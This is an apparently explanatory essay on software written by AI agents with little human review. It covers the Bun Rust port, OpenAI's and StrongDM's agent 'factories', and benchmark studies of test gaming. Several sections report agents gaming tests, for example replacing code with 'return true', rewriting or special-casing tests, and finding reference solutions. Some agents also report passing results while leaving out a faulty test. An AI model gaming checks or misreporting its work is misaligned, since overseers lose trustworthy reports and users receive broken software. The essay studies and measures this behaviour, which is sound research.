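The port took 11 days and 6,778 commits from start to merge, and it added just over a million lines. Sumner puts the token cost at about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, although Willison notes that Anthropic's employees don't pay for their tokens. In Gergely's article, the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto calls the price "an incredible deal". The $165,000 covers only the work before the merge, not Sumner's time or the months of fixes before the release.

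### What the test suite missed

On Debian Linux, the suite contained 60,624 tests with 1,386,826 checks. Sumner reports that the agents did not skip or delete any tests. Critics cited by Techzine say that some tests were modified so that the Rust version would pass. Both statements could be true, because modifying a test is different from skipping or deleting it.

A team can have good reasons to change a test. One test gave Bun a file with 25,000 levels of nesting and required an error, because reading such a file used to take too much memory. The Rust version needed less memory and could read the file, so it failed the test. But a change can also weaken a test, as in Anthropic's rewrite of its own service, so someone has to read each change to check whether it is justified.

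By 8 July, people had found 19 regressions in the port, and the team had fixed them all. If each came from a different file, the agents ported nearly 99% of the 1,448 files without a known error. That is slightly better than the 98% per task in the forty-task project, but it still leaves many bugs in a port this large.

Most of the 19 came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. The clearest example is an assertion, a check that stops the program if something that should be true isn't. One assertion in Bun both added a file to the list that Bun uses to update a web page while a programmer is editing it and checked that the file was in the right place.

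In Zig, Bun did both every time. The agents translated the line with Rust's `debug_assert!`, whose contents run in development builds but are left out of the release builds users get. The release builds therefore lost the code that adds the file.

A guesthouse might tell its staff, "Check that the key is on hook 12 after you hang it up." If the owner later says they can skip all checks on busy days, someone may skip the whole instruction and never hang up the key. In Bun, this kind of mistake caused pages in some projects to show an error instead of updating. Development builds worked, so a test would have found the problem only if it ran a release build and edited an affected kind of project.

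This error was also hard for the reviewers to catch, because they were comparing the new code with the old and the two lines looked almost identical. The worker and both reviewers could easily have missed it for the same reason.

Three other regressions came from similar differences:

- Bun crashed when it read certain text files with an odd number of bytes. The Zig version had ignored the last byte.
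- Bun printed the package name `oxfmt` as `oxfmtr`, because it mistook part of a formatting code for text.
- Bun could store only 270,272 long file names instead of 8.4 million, and some real projects reached the new limit.

The third regression came from another stand-in. An agent had entered 64 where the Zig code used 2,048 and commented that a later stage would supply the real value, but none did. The code still compiled and passed the tests. Sumner's rule against workarounds had not removed all of the stand-ins.

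### What Sumner read and checked

Sumner watched the workflows for most of the 11 days, read their output and had Claude change them when something went wrong. Before merging, he confirmed that the tests were really running and tried several commands on his own computer. He also checked that the reviewers were catching differences between the Zig and Rust versions and enforcing the guide. He read "a lot of the code" himself, with the two versions side by side.

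He can't have read all of it closely. To read a million lines in 11 days, he would have had to read more than one and a half lines per second for 16 hours a day, with no time left to supervise the agents. Like the agents, he was looking for differences between the two versions, and the `debug_assert!` line made them look alike.

Sumner's experience probably mattered more than the number of lines he read. He had worked on Bun for five years and had ported its first component by hand from a third language. The three hours of discussion produced a useful guide partly because he already knew which questions to ask. Gergely concludes that another team would need an engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely good test suite and a willingness to spend a lot on tokens without knowing how well it will work.

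### Objections from Zig's creator and others

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, published the best-known criticism a day after Sumner's article. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), he asks why anyone should trust the test suite to catch bugs in a million lines of "unreviewed slop" when it had missed so many in the Zig version. Kelley isn't neutral. Bun had donated $60,000 a year to the foundation behind Zig, the donations stopped after Anthropic bought Bun, and he criticizes Sumner bitterly and personally. He does acknowledge that he hadn't thought the technology could manage the port.

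His question about the tests has a partial answer. The tests were mainly needed to show that the Rust version behaved like the Zig version, including its faults. Finding memory errors was more the job of Rust's compiler, which checks for them in a way the tests never did. Neither the tests nor the compiler reliably catches new mistakes in behaviour that no test covers, and the 19 regressions show that some got through.

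"Unreviewed" is accurate only in the sense that no person read most of the code. Agents reviewed it, and Sumner read part of it. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) argues that the guide, the trial and the reviews were serious engineering, not a single careless prompt. That is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't show how many errors remain.

Kelley also argues that Bun's team could have fixed Bun's bugs without leaving Zig by spending more time on them. He attributes the speed increase, which Sumner measured at 2% to 5%, to an optimisation that Zig also supports, and he thinks the smaller program file has nothing to do with Rust. Sumner's account partly contradicts this last point, because the port itself made the file 3.8 to 6.8 megabytes smaller before the team did any further work to shrink it. But Sumner admits that the old code had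 overused a Zig feature that makes files larger, and the team could have corrected that without changing languages.

A group of programmers has since tested something close to Kelley's claim. OpenNET's *Представлены Buz и Cruller, форки JavaScript-платформы Bun, продолжающие развитие на языке Zig* describes two projects that continue Bun in Zig. One, Cruller, reduced the file from 88 to 73 megabytes and runs at about the same speed. It left out the package manager and several other parts, so the comparison is biased toward Zig.

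The two men also disagree about fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of random inputs to find crashes. Sumner writes that his team fuzzed the Zig version around the clock. Kelley says the team told him in calls that they did no fuzzing. They may be describing different periods, but neither gives dates.

Other critics doubt that the port made Bun much safer. Piirainen, who has used Bun since 2022, argues in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* that the amount of `unsafe` code undermines the reason for the port. In July, about 27,000 of 780,000 lines were unsafe. Sumner answers that 78% of the unsafe blocks are a single line, such as a call to a C library, and that he expects the number of blocks to fall. The share of lines is a poor measure of the risk, because one bad unsafe line can damage memory that safe code depends on.

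A day after the merge, someone reported that the code failed a check by Miri, a tool that detects certain memory errors in Rust. According to *Opinion on Bun's RIIR* (2026), Bun's bot wrote a fix and Claude reviewed it. By July, the team was running Miri in CI on a growing part of the code. They would probably have found this problem themselves if they had run Miri before the merge.

Jarred Sumner also lost some trust by deciding so quickly. On 5 May, he wrote that there was "a very high chance" he would throw the code away, and nine days later he merged it. He explained on Hacker News that when he wrote the first comment, the program could not even print its version number, and that he had not expected it to work so soon.

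### After the merge

Claude Code switched to the Rust version of Bun on 17 June, about two months before that version's stable release. Sumner reports that Claude Code then started 10% faster on Linux and that hardly anyone noticed the change. Willison (2026) examined his own copy of Claude Code and found the new Bun version number and the names of 563 Rust files inside it. Many people were therefore already running the port, though mostly through this one program, whose makers also own Bun.

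Prisma, an outside company that runs customers' programs on its servers, had found memory leaks in the Zig version of Bun. It had also found that database connections did not recover after it paused and restarted a machine. Prisma tested a preview of the Rust version, which handled both problems, and then launched a public service on it (Prisma, 2026).

Sumner had announced the stable release for 7 July, but *Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026) dates it to 20 August, 14 weeks after the 11-day port. The team also added many features in that time, so the port did not cause all of the delay. The article reports lower memory use, faster starts and more than 2,900 issues fixed since version 1.3.0, including some fixed before the port. On Macs, the program file grew by about a megabyte.

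*Bun v1.4.1* (Sumner, 2026) reports another 202 fixed issues by 4 September, and *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) reports 166 on 10 October. These totals don't separate porting mistakes from older bugs. Sumner's count of 19 regressions dates from before the stable release, so the true number is probably higher now.

The evidence on security is thin. By July, Anthropic's security tool had reviewed Bun in 11 rounds and the team had dealt with the findings, but Sumner does not describe them. Fuzzing had run the parts of Bun that read code and data files 100 billion times and led to about 15 pull requests, which people reviewed. In September, Arawa's list of publicly reported security flaws contained two entries for Bun, both older than the port. That is mildly reassuring, but the stable version was only a few weeks old.

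Agents now do most of the work on Bun as well. Piirainen counted about 15,800 commits by its bot in the month before the release, compared with 790 by Sumner. That is about 22 bot commits an hour, day and night, far more than one person could read closely. Piirainen also counted more than 5,000 open pull requests. Sumner said in August that most of the project's pull requests now come from "Claude prompting Claude".

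## Two teams that do not require people to read the code

Sumner read part of the Bun port himself and knew the original program well. Two other teams, which started in the summer of 2025, tried to work without a reader like him. At OpenAI, engineers may read a change before it is added to the project, but they don't have to. At StrongDM, which sells software that controls who can log in to a company's systems, three engineers made a rule that people must not review code.

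Both teams described their methods in February 2026. They replaced human readers with nearly opposite kinds of checks. OpenAI's team wrote many rules about how the code should be built, while StrongDM's team tested what the software did without examining the code.

### A million lines that nobody typed

In *Harness engineering*, Ryan Lopopolo (2026) describes an internal OpenAI product that began as an empty repository in late August 2025. Codex wrote all of it, including the tests, documentation and CI settings. Five months later, the repository held about a million lines, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Three engineers were responsible for most of this work, and the team later grew to seven. Hundreds of OpenAI employees had used the product, and some outsiders were testing an early version.

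Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long. But in *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, an interview recorded in early March, he told Latent Space that for the first month and a half he was ten times slower than if he had written the code himself. When an agent failed, the team split the task into smaller pieces or built the tool the agent lacked, rather than taking over.

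Reading everything became difficult because of the volume of code. Each engineer merged 3.5 pull requests a day, and the average pull request added about 670 lines, for a daily total of over 2,300 lines. At five lines a minute, reading that would take nearly eight hours.

Newer models then made the agents faster. Lopopolo told Latent Space that the rate rose to between five and ten pull requests per engineer per day in January, after the team switched to GPT-5.2. Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026) reports a rise from 3.5 to 70 pull requests per engineer per week by June. The 3.5 was probably meant to be per day, which would make the increase about fourfold instead of twentyfold.

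### From a request to a merged change

The product is a desktop application. As an example of an instruction that agents can now follow, Lopopolo gives "ensure service startup completes in under 800ms". The measurement in step 2 is invented, but the steps follow his accounts:

1. An engineer puts the request in a ticket, and Codex starts work in its own copy of the code.
2. Codex launches the application with separate logs and performance measurements, and finds that startup takes 1,400 milliseconds.
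3. It searches the logs for the slow part, changes the code, restarts the application and measures again, until the figure is below 800.
4. It reviews its own change, runs the tests and opens a pull request. For a visible change, it attaches a video of the application working.
5. Reviewer agents comment. Codex must answer each comment, but it can fix the problem, postpone it or reject the comment.
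6. Codex repairs failed CI runs, resolves merge conflicts and merges the change.

Codex asks a person only when it needs a judgement. Because step 3 can repeat many times, the team kept the application's build time under a minute. Some runs still last more than six hours, often overnight.

Engineers originally read changes before merging them. In an April talk, also called *Harness Engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), Lopopolo says they stopped because pull requests had to wait for a reader, and the longer they waited, the more they conflicted with other changes. According to Tessl, the team could no longer keep up once its third engineer joined. Lopopolo gives no date for the switch, but by February human review was optional, and in early March he said most of it happened after merging.

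People on Lopopolo's team still approved some changes before merging, but often without close review, so the "0% human review" in the Latent Space episode's title goes further than what he described. The team had built a program called Symphony that hands tickets to agents and can pass a finished change to a person for a quick yes or no. After a no, Symphony throws the work away and starts again, ideally once someone has worked out what the agent was missing. Lopopolo also mentioned glancing at a change in his browser and approving it.

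People also keep control of releases. An engineer decides when to prepare a new version, and a person must approve a short trial of the finished application before users get it. This gives the team time to find a bad change after merging it, unlike a team that publishes every change to a website immediately.

Lopopolo compares himself to a technical lead with 500 programmers, who reads a sample of the code to learn where they are struggling. Suppose agents merge 500 changes a week and people read 25 at random. If the agents repeat a mistake in 10% of the changes, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 93% (1 − 0.9^25). If a serious bug is in only one change, the chance of reading that change is 5%. Sampling is therefore good for finding mistakes that agents repeat often, but it will miss most bugs that occur only once.

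### How a missing timeout became a rule

Lopopolo describes an alert caused by a network request that lacked a timeout, a limit on how long a program will wait for an answer. He had Codex add one and asked it to change the project's reliability document to require timeouts on all network requests. Reviewer agents read that document when they check new code. The team can also turn such a rule into a lint, a small program that searches the code for violations and blocks them.

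The lint is the strongest of these measures, like the operating system's limits in the Bun port, but it can only check that a timeout exists. If an agent sets the timeout to ten minutes, the user may still think the application has frozen.

The team first tried to put all its guidance into one large instruction file, but it took up space in the context window, went out of date and was hard to check automatically. They replaced it with a list of about 100 lines that points to shorter documents on the design, current plans, known weaknesses and other subjects. CI checks that these documents are current and link to each other, and an agent regularly looks for passages that no longer match the code. Decisions made in a chat or a meeting have to go into the repository, because the agents can't see them anywhere else.

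Other rules concern the structure of the program. Each part of the application has the same layers, from data types to screens, and code may depend on other layers in one direction only. One test rejects files longer than 350 lines. When code breaks a rule, the error message explains how to fix it, so an agent gets the instruction when it needs it. By April, the team had divided the application into 750 packages, which would be excessive for seven programmers but helps keep many agents from interfering with each other's work.

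Each reviewer agent has a speciality, such as security or reliability. At first, the agent writing the code accepted every comment, and some changes were never finished. Lopopolo's team then told reviewers to lean towards merging and to report only problems above a certain severity. Sumner, by contrast, had told his reviewers to assume each change was wrong.

Lopopolo's choice makes sense if mistakes are easy to fix later, and he admits that such loose rules would be irresponsible on a project that produced code more slowly. The loose rules also increase the risk that reviewers will excuse real bugs, as Rajasekaran's evaluator did. The result depends on how soon someone notices the bug, and Lopopolo doesn't report how long that usually takes.

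He is stricter about plans. In the April talk, he warned that anyone who approves a plan without reading it may be giving the agent instructions they don't want. He usually skips the plan and relies on the ticket. If a team uses a plan, he recommends that a person review every line before the work starts.

### Fridays spent on clean-up

Agents copy the patterns they find in a project, including the bad ones. If one agent writes its own function for formatting dates instead of using the shared one, later agents may copy it, and anyone who wants to change the date format will have to find every version. The team used to spend every Friday cleaning up such code.

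This took too much time as the code grew, so the engineers turned the corrections they kept making into written principles. Background agents now look for code that departs from them, grade each part of the application and propose small repairs. Most repairs take less than a minute to review, according to Lopopolo, and can then be merged automatically. Tessl reports that a person gives each proposal a thumbs up or down, and the agents use that feedback in the next round.

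The clean-up keeps the code consistent, but the engineers can still miss changes to it. A teammate once replaced the tool that agents used to operate the application, and Lopopolo didn't notice for about three weeks. This did no harm because the replacement worked. He also told Latent Space that he had often lost track of the state of the code, and that the team needed a 45-minute meeting every day to share what had changed.

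He still spends much of his time steering agents on difficult restructuring work and on new products with no existing screens to copy. He does not expect the method to work everywhere, because his team started with an empty repository and designed it for agents.

### Böckeler's question about behaviour

Within a week of the February article, Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, responded with a memo also titled *Harness Engineering*. Böckeler (2026) observes that the article's measures are meant to keep the code orderly and easy to maintain, but that it lacks "verification of functionality and behaviour", meaning checks that the product does what its users need. She also points out that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain software.

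The criticism is slightly too strong if taken literally, because the article describes agents that reproduce a bug in the running application, record it on video, fix it and record the result. But the agent that fixes the bug also chooses what to record, so the guesthouse worker could have recorded a download that worked but contained the wrong March bookings.

Lopopolo's April talk partly fills the gap. An engineer with a good sense of the product had written down what a test plan should contain, including the tasks that matter most to users. Reviewer agents can now check that each visible change has such a plan and the evidence the plan requires. He also admitted that when the team first released the application, its agents were bad at testing the finished version. They had no tools to download and open it, and no instructions on what to try. That supports Böckeler's criticism, at least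 for the early releases.

She also doubts that the method would transfer easily to older software. A team that applied strict rules to an untidy program might get more warnings than it could handle. In a note she added later, she writes that a good harness should direct people's attention to where it matters most and need not eliminate the need for it.

The OpenAI account shows that a small team can deliver an application to hundreds of colleagues while reading little of its code in advance. Outsiders can't tell how good the application is, because Lopopolo gives no defect rate and they can't inspect the code. The colleagues who used it could report problems directly to the team.

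### Hidden scenarios instead of tests

StrongDM's team began on 14 July 2025 with the rule that nobody would write code by hand. Justin McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, recalls that the agents did not get far until the team added tests, and that the agents then began to cheat. One trick was to replace a piece of code with `return true`, which gives the result "yes" every time. If the original code was meant to control who may open a file, the replacement passes a test in which an authorised employee opens the file, but it also lets in everyone else.

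Agents could also rewrite any test stored with the code, so the team switched to scenarios, descriptions of someone using the product from start to finish, and often kept them where the worker agents couldn't see them. Navan Chauhan, another member of the team, likewise recommends checking work independently of the agent's own claims in *How to Build Your Own Software Factory* (2026).

In a scenario for a product like StrongDM's, a new employee might ask in Slack for access to the payroll spreadsheet, and her manager might approve it for one day. She should be able to open the file that day but not the next. Code that always grants access would fail on the second day.

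A language model judges whether each run would probably have satisfied the user. McCarthy calls the share of successful runs "satisfaction". For example, if 50 scenarios are run 20 times each and the judge accepts 970 of the 1,000 runs, satisfaction is 97%. This measure suits products that contain language models, because such products may behave differently on each run.

But an average can hide a serious fault. If 49 scenarios always succeed and the payroll scenario always fails, satisfaction is 98%, although former employees might be able to read everyone's salary. A team would need to require some scenarios to pass, whatever the average. The judge can also be too lenient. If 10% of runs fail and the judge accepts half of those, measured satisfaction is 95% instead of 90%.

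McCarthy compares the scenarios to a holdout set, the machine-learning equivalent of held-out tests. The comparison is only partly right because, according to StrongDM's *The Principles*, the agents' loop runs until the hidden scenarios pass. Even an agent that learns only that a scenario failed can keep trying changes until one passes, and that change may work only in that scenario. Cursor's test of its SQLite copies was stricter because the agents did not know the test suite existed. StrongDM could get closer to that by using a second set of scenarios only for a final grade.

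### Simulated copies of Slack and Okta

StrongDM's product works with other companies' services, including Slack and the staff login service Okta. Running thousands of tests on the real services would cost money, exceed their usage limits and perhaps look like an attack. So the team had agents build copies of six services, and it calls these copies the "Digital Twin Universe".

Willison visited the team in October 2025 and explains in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* (2026) that the agents received a service's public documentation and wrote a program that responded to requests as the service did. Jay Taylor, who created the copies, also tested them with the libraries that programmers use to connect to the real service. If a library written for Slack works with the copy, the copy correctly reproduces at least the parts of Slack that the library uses.

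The team then compares each copy with the real service until it stops finding differences, according to StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe*. The real service is an oracle for the copy, much as GCC was for Carlini's compiler. This comparison is the best-founded part of the method, but it covers only the behaviour that someone checks. A copy can also become inaccurate when Slack or Okta changes its service.

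Agents can use the copies to run thousands of scenarios an hour and test failures that would be dangerous on a live system. Willison saw a copy of Slack full of simulated employees, who introduced themselves and would soon need access to various systems. The three engineers had built this within three months.

### Costs, attackers and responsibility

McCarthy suggests that a team spend at least $1,000 a day on tokens for each engineer. Willison converts this to about $20,000 a month, or 100 times the price of his own Claude subscription, and finds the method far less interesting if it costs that much. McCarthy's figure is a target, so the actual cost may differ. Lopopolo recommends using a billion tokens a day, which Latent Space prices at $2,000 to $3,000.

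Willison was also surprised that the team had chosen security software, the last thing he would expect anyone to build from unreviewed code. The choice makes the satisfaction measure harder to trust, because scenarios mostly describe what users want to do. Ordinary users would all be satisfied even if there were a hidden way around the login, the kind of unforeseen flaw an attacker looks for.

A person reading the code might notice it, but StrongDM's method rules that out. StrongDM's *Techniques* compares the code to the internal numbers of an AI model, which people judge by their results because they can't read them, but people can read code. The approach also has the opposite weakness to OpenAI's, because scenarios are a poor test of whether the code will be easy to change a year later.

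Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) raises the question of who is responsible when such software fails. The article argues that the law assumes someone looked at the work, but no person reviewed the code, wrote the test or built the copied service that the code ran against. This understates what people do. StrongDM writes on its blog that people define what the system should do, which scenarios it must handle and what limits apply. A customer could reasonably hold them responsible for a missing scenario, but fault would be harder to assign if the scenario existed and the judge wrongly accepted the result.

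Some programmers have since argued for reading part of the code. *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates* (2026) recommends a "lights-on" factory, in which people review the places where automatic checks tend to fail or where a choice affects later maintenance. Dex Horthy's *why software factories fail* (2026) is more hostile, presenting Lopopolo's article as part of a general push to use more tokens and treat people as the bottleneck. At the conference where Lopopolo said that code is free, another speaker told programmers to read every line, according to a later talk published by AI Engineer.

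### Both projects later in 2026

Lopopolo was still presenting his method in June, and StrongDM was still updating its factory in late September. At that point, StrongDM's *Weather Report* (2026) listed Opus 5.5 as its model for reviewing security and criticising the software's design, and GPT-5.6 Sol as its model for organising the testing. The team therefore no longer seems to judge the software only by its external behaviour, although the extra reviewers are also agents.

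Like Lopopolo, McCarthy gives no defect rate, and readers can't use "satisfaction" in place of one without seeing the scenarios and the judge's decisions. StrongDM has published some of its work, though. CXDB, its program for storing agents' conversations, had about 32,000 lines when Willison looked at it in February. Anyone can read that code and look for bugs, but it is a much smaller program than OpenAI's, and outsiders can learn little from it about how the factory's access-control software would withstand an attack.

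## Experiments on whether passing tests means correct work

The teams in the previous sections relied heavily on passing tests, and most learned only afterwards what the tests had missed. Sumner's team, for instance, found 19 regressions in a port that had passed more than a million checks. Research groups have studied whether passing tests means correct work in controlled experiments, where they can count how often work that passes its tests is wrong.

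Several of these experiments use SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent gets the description of a problem and the project's code as it was before a programmer fixed it. The benchmark then runs tests that the agent has not seen, some to check that the problem is gone and others to check for regressions. The projects' own programmers wrote these tests, so passing them should be stronger evidence of correct work than passing tests that the agent wrote itself.

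### Passing changes that maintainers would not accept

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examines what happens when a person reviews changes that passed the tests. METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 changes to solve 95 SWE-bench problems, written by agents running on five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these changes, 265 had passed the tests.

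The maintainers did not know whether a person or an agent had written a change. They either accepted it or asked for corrections, and they gave their main reason. METR mixed in 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had merged years before, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of those. Some rejections of agents' work must therefore also reflect taste or changed standards.

METR adjusted for this by dividing each acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Across all problems, the models' adjusted merge rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores, compared with 35 points without the adjustment.

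The maintainers rejected passing changes for three main reasons. Some changes were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some did not solve the problem even though they passed the tests. GPT-5 had more trouble with code quality than the Claude models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored much higher on the tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced more changes that passed without solving the problem.

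"Would not merge" therefore covers more than incorrect code. The guesthouse owner from the first section would not notice if her export ignored a naming convention, although the next programmer might. The difference matters less for a project that people maintain for years, because they have to deal with both kinds of fault.

METR also warns against reading the result as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer would normally revise a change after review. Better instructions would probably fix many of the style problems. The maintainers worked without CI and may have recognised some of the old human changes. The tasks were also small, with human fixes averaging about 17 lines. The newest model tested came out in September 2025, so the "half" figure applies to agents that are now a year old.

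### Tests that no honest solution can pass

METR's maintainers could reject a change without knowing whether the agent had misunderstood the problem or had only been trying to pass the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures only test gaming. Carlini later ran the compiler experiment.

In one experiment, researchers took ordinary programming tasks and changed the tests to contradict the specification. For example, if the specification asks for a function that reports whether a number is prime, a changed test might require the answer "no" for 7. A correct function fails that test. An agent that passes must have altered the test or written code that makes an exception for 7, so every pass counts as gaming and the ideal score is zero.

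The researchers made two versions of each task. In the "one-off" version, they changed a single expected answer, as in the example. In the "conflicting" version, they added a second test that demanded a different answer to the same question. They told the agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong.

GPT-5 still gamed 76% of the one-off tasks based on SWE-bench and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 gamed 50% of the conflicting tasks, and OpenAI's o3 gamed 49%. Rates were far lower on short, self-contained problems, where GPT-5 gamed only 2.9% of the one-off tasks. More capable models generally gamed more tasks, although the newer Claude models in the test gamed fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

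Zhong and colleagues then changed the conditions to see what would help.

| Change | Effect on gaming | Effect on honest work |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the tests | Fell almost to zero | Agents solved fewer ordinary tasks |
| Let agents read the tests but not edit them | Stopped edits, but agents could still write code to fit the faulty test | Agents solved about as many as with full access |
| Give stricter instructions | GPT-5 fell from 92% to 1% on short problems, but only from 66% to 54% on large ones | No significant difference on short problems |
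| Let agents report a conflict and stop | GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9% and o3 from 49% to 12%, with much less effect on Opus 4.1 | Small loss |

The last row is the most useful for someone writing an outline. The agents in the original experiment had been told to report bad tests, but the harness kept prompting them to try again. When the OpenAI models had a way to stop, they mostly used it. In his guide for the Bun port, Sumner similarly told agents to leave a note wherever a direct translation was impossible.

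The same experiment shows a drawback of loops that run until the tests pass. An agent that finds no honest solution can use its remaining attempts to game the tests. Agents could submit up to ten times and saw which tests had failed. Averaged over all models, the extra attempts and feedback raised the honest pass rate from 80% to 83%, but also raised gaming on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%.

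A reviewer agent will catch only some of this gaming. When the researchers showed models the records of gamed runs, the models recognised 86% to 89% of cases on short problems but only 42% to 65% on large ones. The earlier calculation for a forty-task project assumed a check that catches 90% of errors, which looks optimistic for gaming in a large program.

Some of the benchmark's tests were faulty. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reused the tasks based on SWE-bench, 348 of each type, and dropped 54 one-off tasks and 66 conflicting ones because the altered test files did not work. If the original experiment included the same 54 tasks and no agent could pass them, GPT-5 gamed 90% of the working one-off tasks instead of 76%. The real figure is probably between the two, since an agent that edits test files could also have repaired the broken ones.

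### What has changed with the models of 2026

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) applied the same idea to seven newer models. They wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the specification. Every model attempted each task six times, under different levels of pressure and with or without a warning that a person would check its changes.

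| Model | Runs with gaming, out of 120 | Gamed runs in which the agent clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 (65%) | 29% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 (69%) | 36% |
| Kimi K3 | 83 (69%) | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 (86%) | 18% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 (100%) | 0% |

The two Claude models also told the user about the bad test in 238 of their 240 runs. Kimi K3 gamed as often as Qwen but usually admitted it and asked for the test to be corrected, so anyone who read its report would have known. GPT-5.6 Sol often reported only that all five tests passed, which was true but left out that one of them was bad. In 97% of the gamed runs, the agent had mentioned the conflict in its reasoning.

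The instructions in this experiment were ambiguous: they told the agent to follow the specification, but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. Ozer and Nti later added one sentence saying that the specification takes priority and that a failing test with an explanation is acceptable. None of the seven models gamed the tests in any of the next 280 runs.

This result is encouraging for anyone who can foresee the conflict, but it may not carry over to big projects. The *ImpossibleBench* agents had similar guidance, and GPT-5 followed it on short problems but often ignored it on large ones. The 20 tasks here were as simple as checking a palindrome, and the contradiction was easy to see. The warning about a human check was less reliable than the clear rule. It cut gaming from 97% to 75% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 95% to 43% for Kimi K3, but had almost no effect on the other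 models.

Agents also game tests that nobody has tampered with. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, 2026) examined 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. The researchers used model judges to look for evidence that an agent had deliberately passed in a way the task did not allow. The most common way was to find the reference solution, often in the project's version history. The table shows the results for SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified.

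| Company | Earlier model | Next model shown | Newest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

Each figure is the share of passed tasks on which at least one run broke the rules, so the share of individual runs is likely to be lower. A model that stops gaming a task may fail it instead, and failed tasks are excluded from the calculation. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, which had gamed 12 of those 13. But on the 36 tasks that both passed, Fable 5 gamed 67% and Fable 5.1 gamed 11%, so most of the improvement on this set of tasks is real.

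It is less clear how much of the difference comes from the models. Luo and colleagues did not give every model the same access to the internet or to old versions of the code, and they call the comparison descriptive. On another benchmark, Terminal-Bench, the rate was slightly higher for Fable 5.1 (3%) than for Fable 5 (1.5%). Both rates are so low that the gap is probably a single task.

The *ImpossibleBench* rates for GPT-5, o3 and Opus 4.1 no longer describe the leading models. The general rule that more capable models game tests more roughly fitted releases up to the summer of 2026, but the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI break it. Ozer and Nti's figures are recent, but they did not test OpenAI's current flagship, GPT-6 Astra, and their 86% figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is weak evidence of how it behaves.

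*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) goes too far in the other direction by concluding, from tests of Claude Opus 4.8, that recent Claude models no longer have the problem. Luo and colleagues cite an audit by Cursor of 731 runs with Opus 4.8, in which the agent looked up the project's existing fix in 57% of runs. The more useful finding in *Coding or Cheating?* is that more models tended to try gaming the harder tasks, where a person has the most reason to want a trustworthy test. Across eight models, agents tried to game 18 of the 20 tasks.

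### One model with three time horizons

Test gaming can make a capability measurement almost meaningless. METR measures an agent's capability by its task horizon, also called the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that the agent completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would need. A two-hour horizon means that the agent succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. It does not mean that the agent can run for two hours, as eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

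In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR (2026) detected more cheating than it had with any other public model in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids.

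The horizon then depended on how METR counted those runs.

| Treatment of gamed runs | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A simplified example shows why the rule for counting gamed runs matters so much. Suppose ten tasks would each take a person 16 hours, and an agent solves three honestly, games four and fails three. Counting the gamed runs as failures gives a success rate of 30% and a horizon below 16 hours. Counting them as successes gives a success rate of 70% and a horizon above 16 hours. Excluding them leaves three successes in six runs and a horizon of about 16 hours.

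The 71-hour estimate, which leaves out the gamed runs, is the least certain. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR normally counts gamed runs as failures, which gives the estimate closest to what a user could rely on. This may understate the model's ability, because an agent that gamed a task might have solved it honestly if it had been forced to.

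METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend. OpenAI supplied some of those scores and had the right to approve METR's report before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

### Tests that the agents write themselves

Most coding agents also write tests while they work. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) looked for a benefit from these tests in 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. The connection between writing tests and better results was weak, as the three models below show.

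| Model | Tasks with new test files | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2% | 72% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 98% | 63% |

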